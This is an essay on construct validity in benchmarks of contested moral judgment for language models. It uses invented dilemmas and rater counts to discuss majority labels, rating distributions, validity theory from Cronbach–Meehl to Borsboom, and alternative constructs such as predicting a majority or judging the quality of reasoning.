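# Construct validity for benchmarks of contested moral and value judgment

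## What a moral judgment benchmark measures, and where disagreement enters

A moral judgment benchmark is a fixed set of cases for testing how a language model judges right and wrong. The model reads a short description of something a person did and gives a verdict. Researchers compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same cases, and the share that match is the model's score. They commonly interpret a higher score as a better grasp of morality. This interpretation causes little trouble on easy cases, such as stealing from a hospital collection box, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. It is much harder to defend when thoughtful people give opposite answers, because "matching human judgment" then has no obvious meaning.

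### How researchers build one

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches a stored one. Each problem is an item, and the stored answers are the key.

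The answer key for a moral benchmark has to come from people's judgments, whereas an arithmetic key can be calculated. Researchers first collect cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers, 52 of which score models against some reference answer, and found that cases often come from psychological questionnaires, philosophers' thought experiments or online forums where people describe their quarrels. Researchers then show each case to several raters (many papers call them annotators), who form the panel for that item. The answer that most of the panel chose, called the majority label, goes into the key. The model then judges the same items, and the researchers report its accuracy, which is the share of items on which it gave the majority label.

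Benchmarks differ in the answers they allow. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the model to end with either "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable". *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, a crowdsourced collection of moral judgments, and lets the model call each action good, acceptable or wrong.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure almost exactly. It uses 500 items from ETHICS, an older benchmark. For ETHICS, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, had workers relabel each case and discarded those with low agreement. In the 2026 study, three raters from a pool of five judged each item again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the raters' majority label on 88 or 89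 percent of the items. Machidon and colleagues call that label a pragmatic point of comparison and expressly decline to call it moral truth.

### Four dilemmas and ten raters

A small example, with invented cases and counts, shows what happens to disagreement along the way. Ten raters judged four dilemmas in a forced-choice format, which means they had to pick "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for each, with no third option.

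| Item | Case | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because an injured neighbor needs a ride to the hospital. | 10 | 0 | acceptable |
| 2 | A man tells his aunt he loves the sweater she knitted for him, though he dislikes it. | 8 | 2 | acceptable |
| 3 | A woman reports her brother to the tax office for hiding income. | 6 | 4 | acceptable |
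| 4 | A man finds a wallet with the owner's address inside, mails it back and keeps the cash. | 1 | 9 | unacceptable |

The key keeps only the last column, so items 1 and 3 look the same in it, although four of the ten raters thought the woman was wrong to report her brother and none objected to the broken lunch date. The key also omits how close the vote on item 3 was. If two of the six raters in the majority had answered the other way, the key would hold the opposite verdict.

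This affects how models are scored. A model that answers "unacceptable" on item 3 loses as much credit as one that answers "unacceptable" on item 1, even though four people out of ten gave that answer on item 3 and no one did on item 1.

A benchmark builder can keep the raters' votes. The share of raters who chose each answer is the item's rating distribution, also called a soft label. For item 3, it is 60 percent "acceptable" and 40 percent "unacceptable". *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) provides vote counts for some 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each anecdote comes with its top answer and a tally over five possible answers (the author was wrong, the other person was, everybody was, nobody was, or more information is needed). In one anecdote, about closing the door on a salesperson, all seven votes went against the salesperson.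 Many others split the forum, and Lourie and colleagues treat the split as part of what a model should learn to predict.

### Two measurements, one on top of the other

A moral judgment benchmark involves two measurements. Researchers first put a question to raters and record their answers, to find out how people judge the case. They then measure the model against those answers. Either measurement can fail, and no one can tell from the final score which one did.

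*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure something abstract, and only indirectly. A construct is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Moral competence is a construct, which *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, defines as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. This wording follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Validity belongs to a reading of a score, so the same benchmark can support one claim and fail to support another. A model that gave the majority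 label on all four dilemmas would have shown that it can predict the verdicts of most of these raters. The claim that it would also act in accordance with moral principles, as moral competence requires, would need separate evidence.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement would be if it were repeated with other raters or items, or on other occasions. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but wrong. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random errors, which vary from one repetition to the next, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which shift the result in the same direction each time, reduce validity.

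The raters can cause problems with both reliability and validity. Item 3 has a reliability problem because another ten raters might well split four to six, which would flip the key. A validity problem can exist even when the panel is unanimous. If all ten raters took "acceptable" to mean "legal", they would agree, but the key would be about the law. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators of any labeled data can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, so agreement is some evidence of reliability but not proof of validity.

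A model's verdicts can fail in the same two ways. The model may change its verdict when someone rewords the case, or it may reach the majority label for reasons that have little to do with the construct. One item in the study by Machidon and colleagues concerns a driver who, reminded to pay cash at a toll booth, refuses because the car is stolen. All three raters rejected the excuse, as did every model for which the study reports an answer. But two of the three raters marked the excuse as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models all gave "morally wrong" as the main reason, apparently reacting to the theft. A score that counts only verdicts would mark the models correct. That is fair if the score is meant to measure only verdicts, but the difference in reasons is weak evidence against treating it as a measure of moral understanding. The evidence is weak because the reasons a model states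 may not be what produced its answer.

Faults in the two measurements may multiply, as Caban (2026) proposes in *Measurement Without Validity* for three-stage tests of AI agents: if the stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, at most 42 percent remains at the end. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the faults are independent. In a moral benchmark they may well not be, because a model that has learned from the writing of people much like the raters may share their blind spots. A fault in the answer key would then raise the model's score.

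### Why raters give different answers

The six-to-four split on item 3 could have come about in at least four ways, and the count alone cannot tell them apart.

Some of the four dissenters may have made a mistake because they were tired or clicked the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies errors from momentary inattention and fatigue as random disagreement, separate from cases where differing labels are all valid. Researchers can check for such errors by asking the same raters again some weeks later, since raters will probably repeat a judgment they believe but not a mistake. Hardly anyone does this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported measuring whether raters agree with themselves.

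Unclear wording is a different fault, one in the question itself. "Acceptable" might mean lawful, polite, or morally permissible. The prompt in *ProMoral-Bench* asks for what is "socially acceptable", which is not obviously the same as what is right, since the woman in item 3 may do right and still meet with her family's disapproval. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a simpler example from outside ethics. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", one annotator labels Berlin a place and another labels it an organization, and both are following their instructions, which don't specify which label to use. Raters can help catch such items. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) keeps an item only if fewer than half of its raters flag it as unclear. The raters also scored whether a moral standard or a non-moral one, such as etiquette, applied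 to each case, which reveals the ambiguity of a word like "acceptable".

Raters may also disagree because they read the facts differently. Item 3 leaves out how much the brother hid, whether he is poor, and whether his sister warned him first, so raters fill the gaps themselves. If one pictures a landlord with a second set of books and another pictures a man who cleans windows for cash, they are judging different acts, and they might agree about both if the details were given. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Machidon and colleagues told their raters to assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts, which narrows the range of readings, but people differ over what is ordinary.

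The remaining disagreement is sincere, meaning that it persists when each rater has understood the case and answered carefully. Two raters can agree on the sum, the brother's circumstances and the meaning of "acceptable", and still judge the case differently because one ranks loyalty to family above the duty to pay tax.

There is decent evidence that this happens on real items. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated the same 100 dilemmas, with the consequences of each option written out. Their agreement on what would benefit the person described reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on which action was preferable was between 0.32 and 0.36. Three raters are few, and some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. General carelessness is a poor explanation, though, because careless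 raters would have disagreed about the benefits too.

The sources of disagreement also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that ambiguous language can lead people from different groups to systematically different interpretations, so a vague case may divide raters in a way that looks like a clash of values. Identifying the main source still matters because the remedies differ. Builders can re-ask tired raters, rewrite a vague question or supply a missing fact, but if they try to remove sincere disagreement, they make the answer key a worse description of how people judge. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated every low-agreement label as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when widespread low agreement more likely pointed to a defect in the task. The majority label on item 3 would be "acceptable" whether the four dissenters had misclicked or had considered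 the case carefully.

### Judging an act and reporting a value

A rater who answers "Was it acceptable for the woman to report her brother for fraud?" is judging an act, while one who answers "How strongly do you agree that loyalty to family comes first?" is reporting a value. The same rater can agree strongly that family loyalty comes first and still find the woman's report acceptable, because they think the fraud was serious enough to outweigh loyalty. Inferring the verdict from the value requires knowing how much weight the rater gives that value in this case, and people who share the same values often differ on that weight.

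Benchmarks collect both kinds of answer, sometimes under one name. *ABHBench* (2026) describes MoralBench as having one part that tests agreement with moral statements and another built from 132 scenarios in which someone violates a moral norm. A good result on the statements would not by itself show that a model judges the scenarios as people do. Disagreement also differs between the two parts. Social scientists who run value surveys, such as the World Values Survey, report how answers are spread across a population and do not assume that one answer is correct. Scoring such questions against the majority answer would mark respondents wrong for holding a minority value.

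A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which kind it contains. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never defined their terms and some used "morality" as a synonym for "value". Readers often have to read the items to find out what a model had to do.

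## What it takes to show that a score means what it claims

Anyone who interprets a benchmark score as a sign of good moral judgment needs evidence for that interpretation, and the benchmark's name is not evidence. Psychologists have debated for about seventy years what counts as such evidence. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, and benchmark builders now have the same problem with morality.

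### A construct gets its meaning from its relations

Some tests can be validated against an outcome. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks wants only to predict good work, and can check a year later whether the scores did. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests of qualities that no outcome or fixed body of content fully defines.

They answered that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws (often only statistical ones) that tie it to other constructs and to what can be observed. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them against the scores. In one invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results help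 to distinguish the two. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are as informative as the others, because scores that reflected ambition should have correlated with class or career aims.

The method requires that the people who use a construct accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking others, while another also counts repressed hostility, then evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. People disagree about "moral judgment" in the same way. A rater who puts family loyalty above tax law expects a person of good judgment not to report the brother in item 3, while a rater who puts tax law first expects the opposite.

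Cronbach and Meehl also warned against trusting a criterion merely because it comes from outside the test. A psychiatrist may call a patient rigid after seeing him straighten a desk blotter, but that behavior is no better a sample of rigidity than the test the psychiatrist's rating is supposed to check. In a moral benchmark, the panel's votes are the outside criterion. They are also flawed, so a model that disagrees with them has not necessarily judged badly.

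Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this logic into a procedure. Researchers measure several attributes by several methods and set out all the correlations in a matrix. They look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different ways of measuring the same attribute, and discriminant evidence, which is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different attributes. They need both because every test combines an attribute with a method, and a shared method alone can make scores agree. A measure should correlate with a different method's measure of the same attribute, and more strongly than with measures of other attributes, even those that use the same method. The pattern of correlations among the attributes should also be the same across methods.

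Published tests often failed. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, peer ratings of honesty correlated far more strongly with peer ratings of courtesy (0.74) than with honesty as scored from a word-association test (0.12).

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with the two lying on a continuum. If a model does well on two moral benchmarks that both use forum disputes, forced choices and majority labels, that result is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. It also lacks discriminant evidence, which would show that the benchmarks measure something distinct from other abilities. If their scores correlate as strongly with reading comprehension scores as with each other, they give no reason to think the benchmarks measure moral judgment in particular.

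### Six kinds of evidence and the dispute over consequences

By 1995 psychologists had a long list of things that might count as evidence, and Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gathered them under one concept of validity, which covers both the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take on it. Two faults threaten validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). The four dilemmas have both faults. None involves cruelty, and a model that answers "acceptable" to everything scores 75 percent, because three of the four majority labels are "acceptable".

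Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Aspect | What the evidence should show | What the four dilemmas would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the important parts of the construct | A reason for choosing these cases, and many more of them |
| Substantive | Respondents use the processes that the theory describes | Signs that a model weighs loyalty against law on item 3 and doesn't just react to the word "tax" |
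| Structural | The scoring rule fits the structure of the construct | A reason to give every item equal weight |
| Generalizability | The reading holds for other tasks, occasions, raters and groups | Similar results with new cases and a new panel |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Strong correlations with other moral tests and weaker ones with tests of something else |
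| Consequential | Any harm from using the scores does not come from a fault in the test | A check on who loses when people act on the scores |

The last row is the controversial one. Messick counts harm against a test's validity only when it comes from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, and treats other harm as a problem of social policy. Suppose a company chooses a model by its score, and customers from communities that put family first find its advice poor. If the benchmark's builders claimed to measure how people in general judge but left people from those communities off the panel, the measurement is flawed. If they claimed only to measure a particular majority's judgment, the measurement may be sound and the company has misused the score.

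Some measurement specialists objected that including social values overloads the concept of validity. Messick answered that the meaning of a score already contains values, so nobody is adding them. That is hard to deny for a construct called moral competence, since the label itself is praise. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, nonetheless wants to separate what a score means from whether anyone should use it, because the two call for different kinds of justification. This separation is useful for a contested construct, since people who disagree about whether to act on the majority's verdict can still agree that a score predicts it.

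### "This model has good moral judgment", step by step

A builder can't tell from a list of six aspects which evidence to collect first. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes starting from the claim, spelling out each inference that leads from the answers to the conclusion, and judging whether it holds. There are typically four inferences. Scoring turns the answers into a score, generalization extends the score from these items to all similar ones, extrapolation extends it beyond the test, and a decision rule attaches an action to it.

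Suppose two models judge the four dilemmas. Model M gives the majority label every time and scores 100 percent. Model N differs only on item 3, where it answers "unacceptable", and scores 75 percent. Someone concludes that M has good moral judgment, and better judgment than N.

To support the scoring step, the builder has to show that raters understood the question, that the software read each model's verdict correctly, and that the key is defensible. For items 1 and 4, where the panel split ten to zero and nine to one, the key looks safe enough. For item 3, the key implies that "acceptable" is the better answer, and if the four dissenters disagreed sincerely, the only support for this is a majority vote. If the key used the dissenters' answer for that item, N would score 100 percent and M would drop to 75. The ranking of the two models therefore depends entirely on which side of a moral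 disagreement the builder writes into the key. The scoring step does support a weaker claim, that M matched what most of these ten people said.

Generalization needs a defensible sample of cases and an estimate of uncertainty. Four items are far too few. A model that would match the majority on only 80 percent of all everyday dilemmas has a 41 percent chance of matching it on all four. The raters are also a sample. If 60 percent of the population would answer "acceptable" on item 3, a new panel of ten has about a one in six chance of a majority for "unacceptable" and a one in five chance of a tie. Adding raters would reduce this sampling error but not sincere disagreement. A panel of ten thousand would still split roughly six to four, and the split might reverse among people with different views on family and the state.

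Extrapolation extends the claim from verdicts on short cases to moral competence, which is about how a model acts. The evidence would have to connect scores with how a model behaves when nobody asks it for a verdict. Suppose researchers watch M advise a man who has found out about his sister's undeclared income, and ask judges to rate the advice. M suggests reporting her. Judges who share the dissenters' view will give low marks to advice that others praise, so the two groups will disagree about whether the same observation supports or refutes the extrapolation. This is the same problem as with aggressiveness, and a larger study would document the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

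A family advice service might decide to use any model that scores at least 75 percent. It would need evidence about the cut-off and the consequences of errors on each side of it, as well as a reason to trust the total. Messick noticed a gap of this kind in an earlier argument by Kane about a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and Kane had not examined whether it should. The gap is obvious here, because Model N, which sided with four raters out of ten on one hard case, gets the same 75 percent as a model that calls everything acceptable, including keeping the cash from a stranger's wallet. Even if a model had a perfect total, some clients would receive advice that they sincerely judge to be wrong. The people who run the service would have to decide whether to accept that, because a score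 cannot settle it.

In Kane's account of the argument-based approach, an interpretation that its proponents have not defined well is not valid, whatever evidence they have. "This model has good moral judgment" fails this requirement before any of the four inferences is tested. A builder could instead claim that the model predicts the verdicts of most people like these raters on everyday dilemmas like these. That claim is less interesting, but it could hold up under the four inferences, and the builder could collect the evidence for it.

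### Does moral judgment have to exist?

Messick and Kane both treat validity as a matter of how well evidence supports a conclusion. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that this confuses validity with the way people find out about it. On this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the doctoral thesis that also contains this argument, Borsboom insists on causation because almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so if correlation were enough, every test would measure everything. Unlike most validity theorists, Borsboom also accepts that validity does not come in degrees and that an unreliable test can be valid, because whether a test measures an attribute is a separate question from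 how well it does so.

The condition holds for M and N only if there is an attribute that models can have more or less of, and a difference in that attribute caused their scores to differ. The claim fails if something else caused the difference in scores. For example, M's training text may have contained a nearly identical quarrel, or M may lean toward "acceptable" when a case is close. To rule out such causes, researchers would have to study how the models produce their answers. A correlation with another benchmark would not be enough, because it could have the same cause.

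Sincere disagreement makes the existence condition harder to meet. A language model could well have a capacity to predict what most people will say, and measuring it doesn't require settling whether the woman in item 3 was right. But a capacity to recognize what is right requires item 3 to have a right answer, and a six-to-four vote is poor evidence of what that answer is. "Moral judgment" may also cover two attributes, such as a sense of family obligation and an impartial regard for law, which push the answer to item 3 in opposite directions. In that case there would be no single attribute for the score to measure.

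Defenders of Messick and Kane reply that a test user can justify a conclusion without first proving that a hidden attribute exists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes this position and cites Kane for the point that inferring an attribute's existence from behavior takes particularly strong evidence. There is little such evidence for language models. Researchers studying their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and Freiesleben finds nothing comparable yet for a capability as broad as reasoning. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that Borsboom's view also requires a philosophical commitment, because tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism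 is true, roughly the view that the unobservable things in our best theories are real.

The reply works well for the narrow claim about predicting a majority, because that claim doesn't assume a hidden moral faculty. It works less well for a claim of "good moral judgment". People who hear that phrase expect the answers to come from something stable that will also operate in untested situations, which is a belief about causes. A benchmark builder who wants to encourage that belief has to answer Borsboom's question.

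### What benchmark builders report

Few benchmark builders get as far as these disputes. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand, kept 445, and coded how each paper defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

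Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 37 percent of all the benchmarks rest on a contested definition, and another 22 percent have no definition. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want, as often targeting contested phenomena such as "harmlessness".

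Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks come from real work could count as evidence. In 35.2 percent, the benchmark was compared with others for similar phenomena, a necessary first step toward convergent evidence. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other papers, readers could mistake a one-item gap, like the one between M and N, for a real difference.

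The reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers twice, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement people would reach by choosing answers at random. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer for about 76 percent of the papers. The near-even division between contested and agreed definitions could therefore look rather different with other reviewers. The 16.0 percent figure is probably more reliable, since a statistical test is easier to identify than a contested concept.

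### Explicit networks and statistical estimates

Freiesleben proposes returning to the nomological network, an idea from 1955. Researchers should draw up this network for the capability they want to measure before writing any items. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, with a network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities and those capabilities under a general factor. Researchers then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. They combine the task scores into a capability score and test it across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the correlations differ from these predictions, either the benchmarks or the network must change, and Freiesleben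 would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists themselves follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben fairly answers that giving one more test to the same language models is easy, unlike giving dozens of tests to the same people.

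Moral judgment raises a problem that better data won't remove. Researchers can start from a widely accepted theory of reasoning, but it is hard to name one for moral judgment. A builder who counts family loyalty as part of good judgment would predict that high scorers give weight to kinship, while a builder who thinks good judgment is impartial would predict that they don't. Both could follow all the steps, find the correlations they predicted and end up with sound benchmarks, yet the two benchmarks would rank M and N in opposite orders. Freiesleben accepts that researchers with different networks have different constructs. An explicit network is still useful because it turns a dispute over a word into two claims that researchers can test separately, but the resulting score can measure moral judgment only as that network defines it.

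The statistical route also depends on a definition, though it looks more neutral. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough bounds on a test's validity. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in its scores (the square of 0.40) is irrelevant. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, then tentatively at least 36 percent is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36 and 84 percent. Suppose a moral benchmark correlates 0.40 with a test of respect for the law. The shared 16 percent of the variation is irrelevant to someone who thinks morality has nothing to do with law, but evidence of validity to someone who regards respect for law as part of morality.

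*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) offers a much more developed approach, the structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences its capabilities and its capabilities influence its scores, with some error. It combines two earlier methods. Social scientists used latent factor models, which explain many benchmark scores by a few hidden capabilities. These ignored the size of the language models, so the main capability they found often just reflected size. Computer scientists used scaling laws to predict scores from size, but ignored measurement error, and the capabilities they extracted were hard to interpret and overfitted to the benchmarks at hand. On a large set of public leaderboard results, the structured capabilities model fitted better for its complexity than the latent factor models and removed the dominant factor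 that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

This is good evidence that statistical models can separate capabilities from size, but it would carry over to moral benchmarks only in part. Kearns argues that combining many imperfect benchmarks should improve an estimate by the law of large numbers, which is right if their faults are independent. But if every moral benchmark in the collection uses majority labels from similar panels, they share a fault, and the factor behind their scores may be only skill at predicting those panels. The statistics would be the same whether a researcher named that factor "moral judgment" or "knowledge of majority opinion".

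Both approaches are most likely to work on cases where rival definitions of good moral judgment agree. Hardly anyone would call it good moral judgment to keep the cash in item 4, so people who disagree about item 3 could still accept a common network for cases like item 4. But capable models may barely differ on such cases. Machidon and colleagues found almost no difference between three leading models on items from ETHICS, which leaves out low-agreement cases. A statistical model needs differences between scores, and with moral judgment many of those differences are likely to come from cases like item 3, where people disagree about which answer shows better judgment.

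## Choosing what to measure when there is no agreed answer

Researchers who include cases like item 3 have to decide what counts as a right answer before they collect any votes. They have at least six options, and each makes the score measure a different construct. The same answers can earn a model full marks on one and poor marks on another.

### Six constructs

The table shows how each construct applies to item 3, in which a woman reports her brother for hiding income. Ten raters split six to four on this item.

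| Construct | A right answer on item 3 | What the designer has to assume | What a high score can never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral correctness | Whichever verdict is true | Some moral verdicts are true, and the designer can find out which | That the key itself is correct |
| Prediction of the majority | "Acceptable" | These are the right people to ask, and their votes count equally | That the majority is right |
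| Match to the rating distribution | 60 percent "acceptable", 40 percent "unacceptable" | The split reflects what people really think and is worth reproducing | Which verdict to act on |
| Prediction of a given person or group | "Unacceptable" for a dissenter, "acceptable" for anyone in the majority | The person or group has a fairly stable moral view | That the view is a good one |
| Staying within the range of reasonable verdicts | Either verdict, if both are reasonable | Some moral disagreements are reasonable, and there is a standard for telling which | That one reasonable verdict is better than another |
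| Quality of reasoning | Either verdict, with good reasons | People who disagree about the verdict can agree on what good reasoning is | That the verdict is right, or that the model would act on it |

Most people would take "good moral judgment" to mean moral correctness. Measuring it also requires the most from designers, who must already know the right answers. If their answer key is wrong about an item, a model that answers it correctly loses credit.

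Predicting the majority and matching the rating distribution both concern what people think, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that always answers "acceptable" to item 3 predicts the majority perfectly but is 40 points off the distribution. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, Ahmad and Takemoto found a similar pattern when they tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. GPT-4 had nearly deterministic preferences where people had moderate ones. Even a perfect match to the distribution would not help the woman in item 3 decide what to do.

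A model that predicts individual judgments can say that one rater will find an act acceptable and another will find it unacceptable, and be right about both. This is close to what Snoswell and colleagues call steerability, the ability of users to adjust a model's moral outlook while using it, for example through a prompt. The danger is that a model could earn full marks by reproducing the view of the one rater who thought it fine to keep the cash in item 4. Snoswell and colleagues therefore want models to be steerable only within commonsense bounds, so they too need some standard of what is reasonable.

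Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 75 percent compared verdicts with a reference answer and 39 percent assessed the quality of the model's reasoning. Only 19 percent tested steerability, and only 15 percent checked whether verdicts were reasonable even when they didn't match a particular answer. Some papers did more than one of these. The 15 percent figure may be too high, since Snoswell and colleagues elsewhere describe checking verdicts against an acceptable range as "still untouched". The 75 percent figure doesn't show how many researchers believe they are measuring moral truth, because a reference answer can represent the truth or just what a crowd said, and readers often can't tell which the researchers had in mind.

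### The case against a ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tried to build Delphi, a much-criticized model, on such answers to moral questions. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a verdict such as "It's bad". Its training data came from five existing datasets, including ETHICS and Scruples. Talat, Blix and colleagues report in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that three crowdworkers judged whether each verdict was plausible, and a simple majority decided.

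Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues object that a system that gives verdicts is telling people what they ought to do, whatever its builders call it. Data that describe people's moral views should include conflicting judgments because people disagree, but a guide to action that included them would contradict itself.

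Their deeper objection is that averaging opinions does not produce a system of ethics. People work out their ethics through argument, and sometimes by rejecting a norm that nearly everyone accepts. An answer key based on the average opinion of a slaveholding society would have counted the early abolitionists' views as wrong. Talat and colleagues also doubt that Delphi's data represent a wide range of people, because the workers who contributed to the source datasets were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. That doubt fits a finding by Fraser and colleagues, cited in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that Delphi's answers put autonomy ahead of community and divinity, as liberal Western moral views tend to.

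The objection about description seems right about Delphi, but it mostly concerns how researchers present their results. "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong" describes people's opinions, while "This is wrong" does not, even if both are based on the same votes. Researchers avoid the problem if they set out to measure how well a model predicts the majority's judgment and report the score as that.

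In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that it is impossible to benchmark whether a model is ethical. Such a benchmark would require moral facts that researchers could know, so it presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts and are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers still dispute this view. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because objective moral values don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni object that benchmark builders take realism for granted, but they don't claim that it is false.

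They also deny that votes can substitute for an agreed answer. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The results show what people say they would choose, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to do the same. Classic dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people at the cost of one, are especially odd test items because philosophers use them to expose tensions between moral theories, and by design they have no right answer.

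LaCroix and Luccioni add that the benchmark would fail even if realism were true, because there are endless rare situations that no dataset covers. This argument is much weaker than the one from realism. A driving test can't cover every situation either, which limits how far its score generalizes but doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. The argument from realism, however, only counts against benchmarks that claim to measure moral correctness. Predicting how a majority or a particular person would judge a case, or how judgments are distributed, requires facts about people, not moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because they would then have to say whose values they mean.

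Snoswell and colleagues follow the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Their argument doesn't depend on metaethics. Researchers who want a single reference answer have to combine conflicting judgments. Different methods of combining them give different answers, and there is no neutral way to choose a method.

### Three consistent raters, one inconsistent key

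Suppose researchers ask three raters for their verdict on item 3 and their reasons for it. All three accept the same rule, that reporting the brother is acceptable if and only if the fraud is serious and serious fraud outweighs family loyalty.

| Rater | Is the fraud serious? | Does serious fraud outweigh family loyalty? | Is it acceptable to report him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
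| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. Most raters say the fraud is serious, and most say serious fraud outweighs loyalty, yet most reject the verdict that follows from these two claims under a rule they all accept. If researchers use the bottom row as the answer key, a model can match all three answers only by contradicting itself.

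The same three people, with the same opinions, would produce opposite answer keys depending on what the researchers ask them to vote on. If they vote only on the verdict, "unacceptable" wins two to one. If they vote on each of the two reasons and the researchers derive the verdict from the results, the key is "acceptable".

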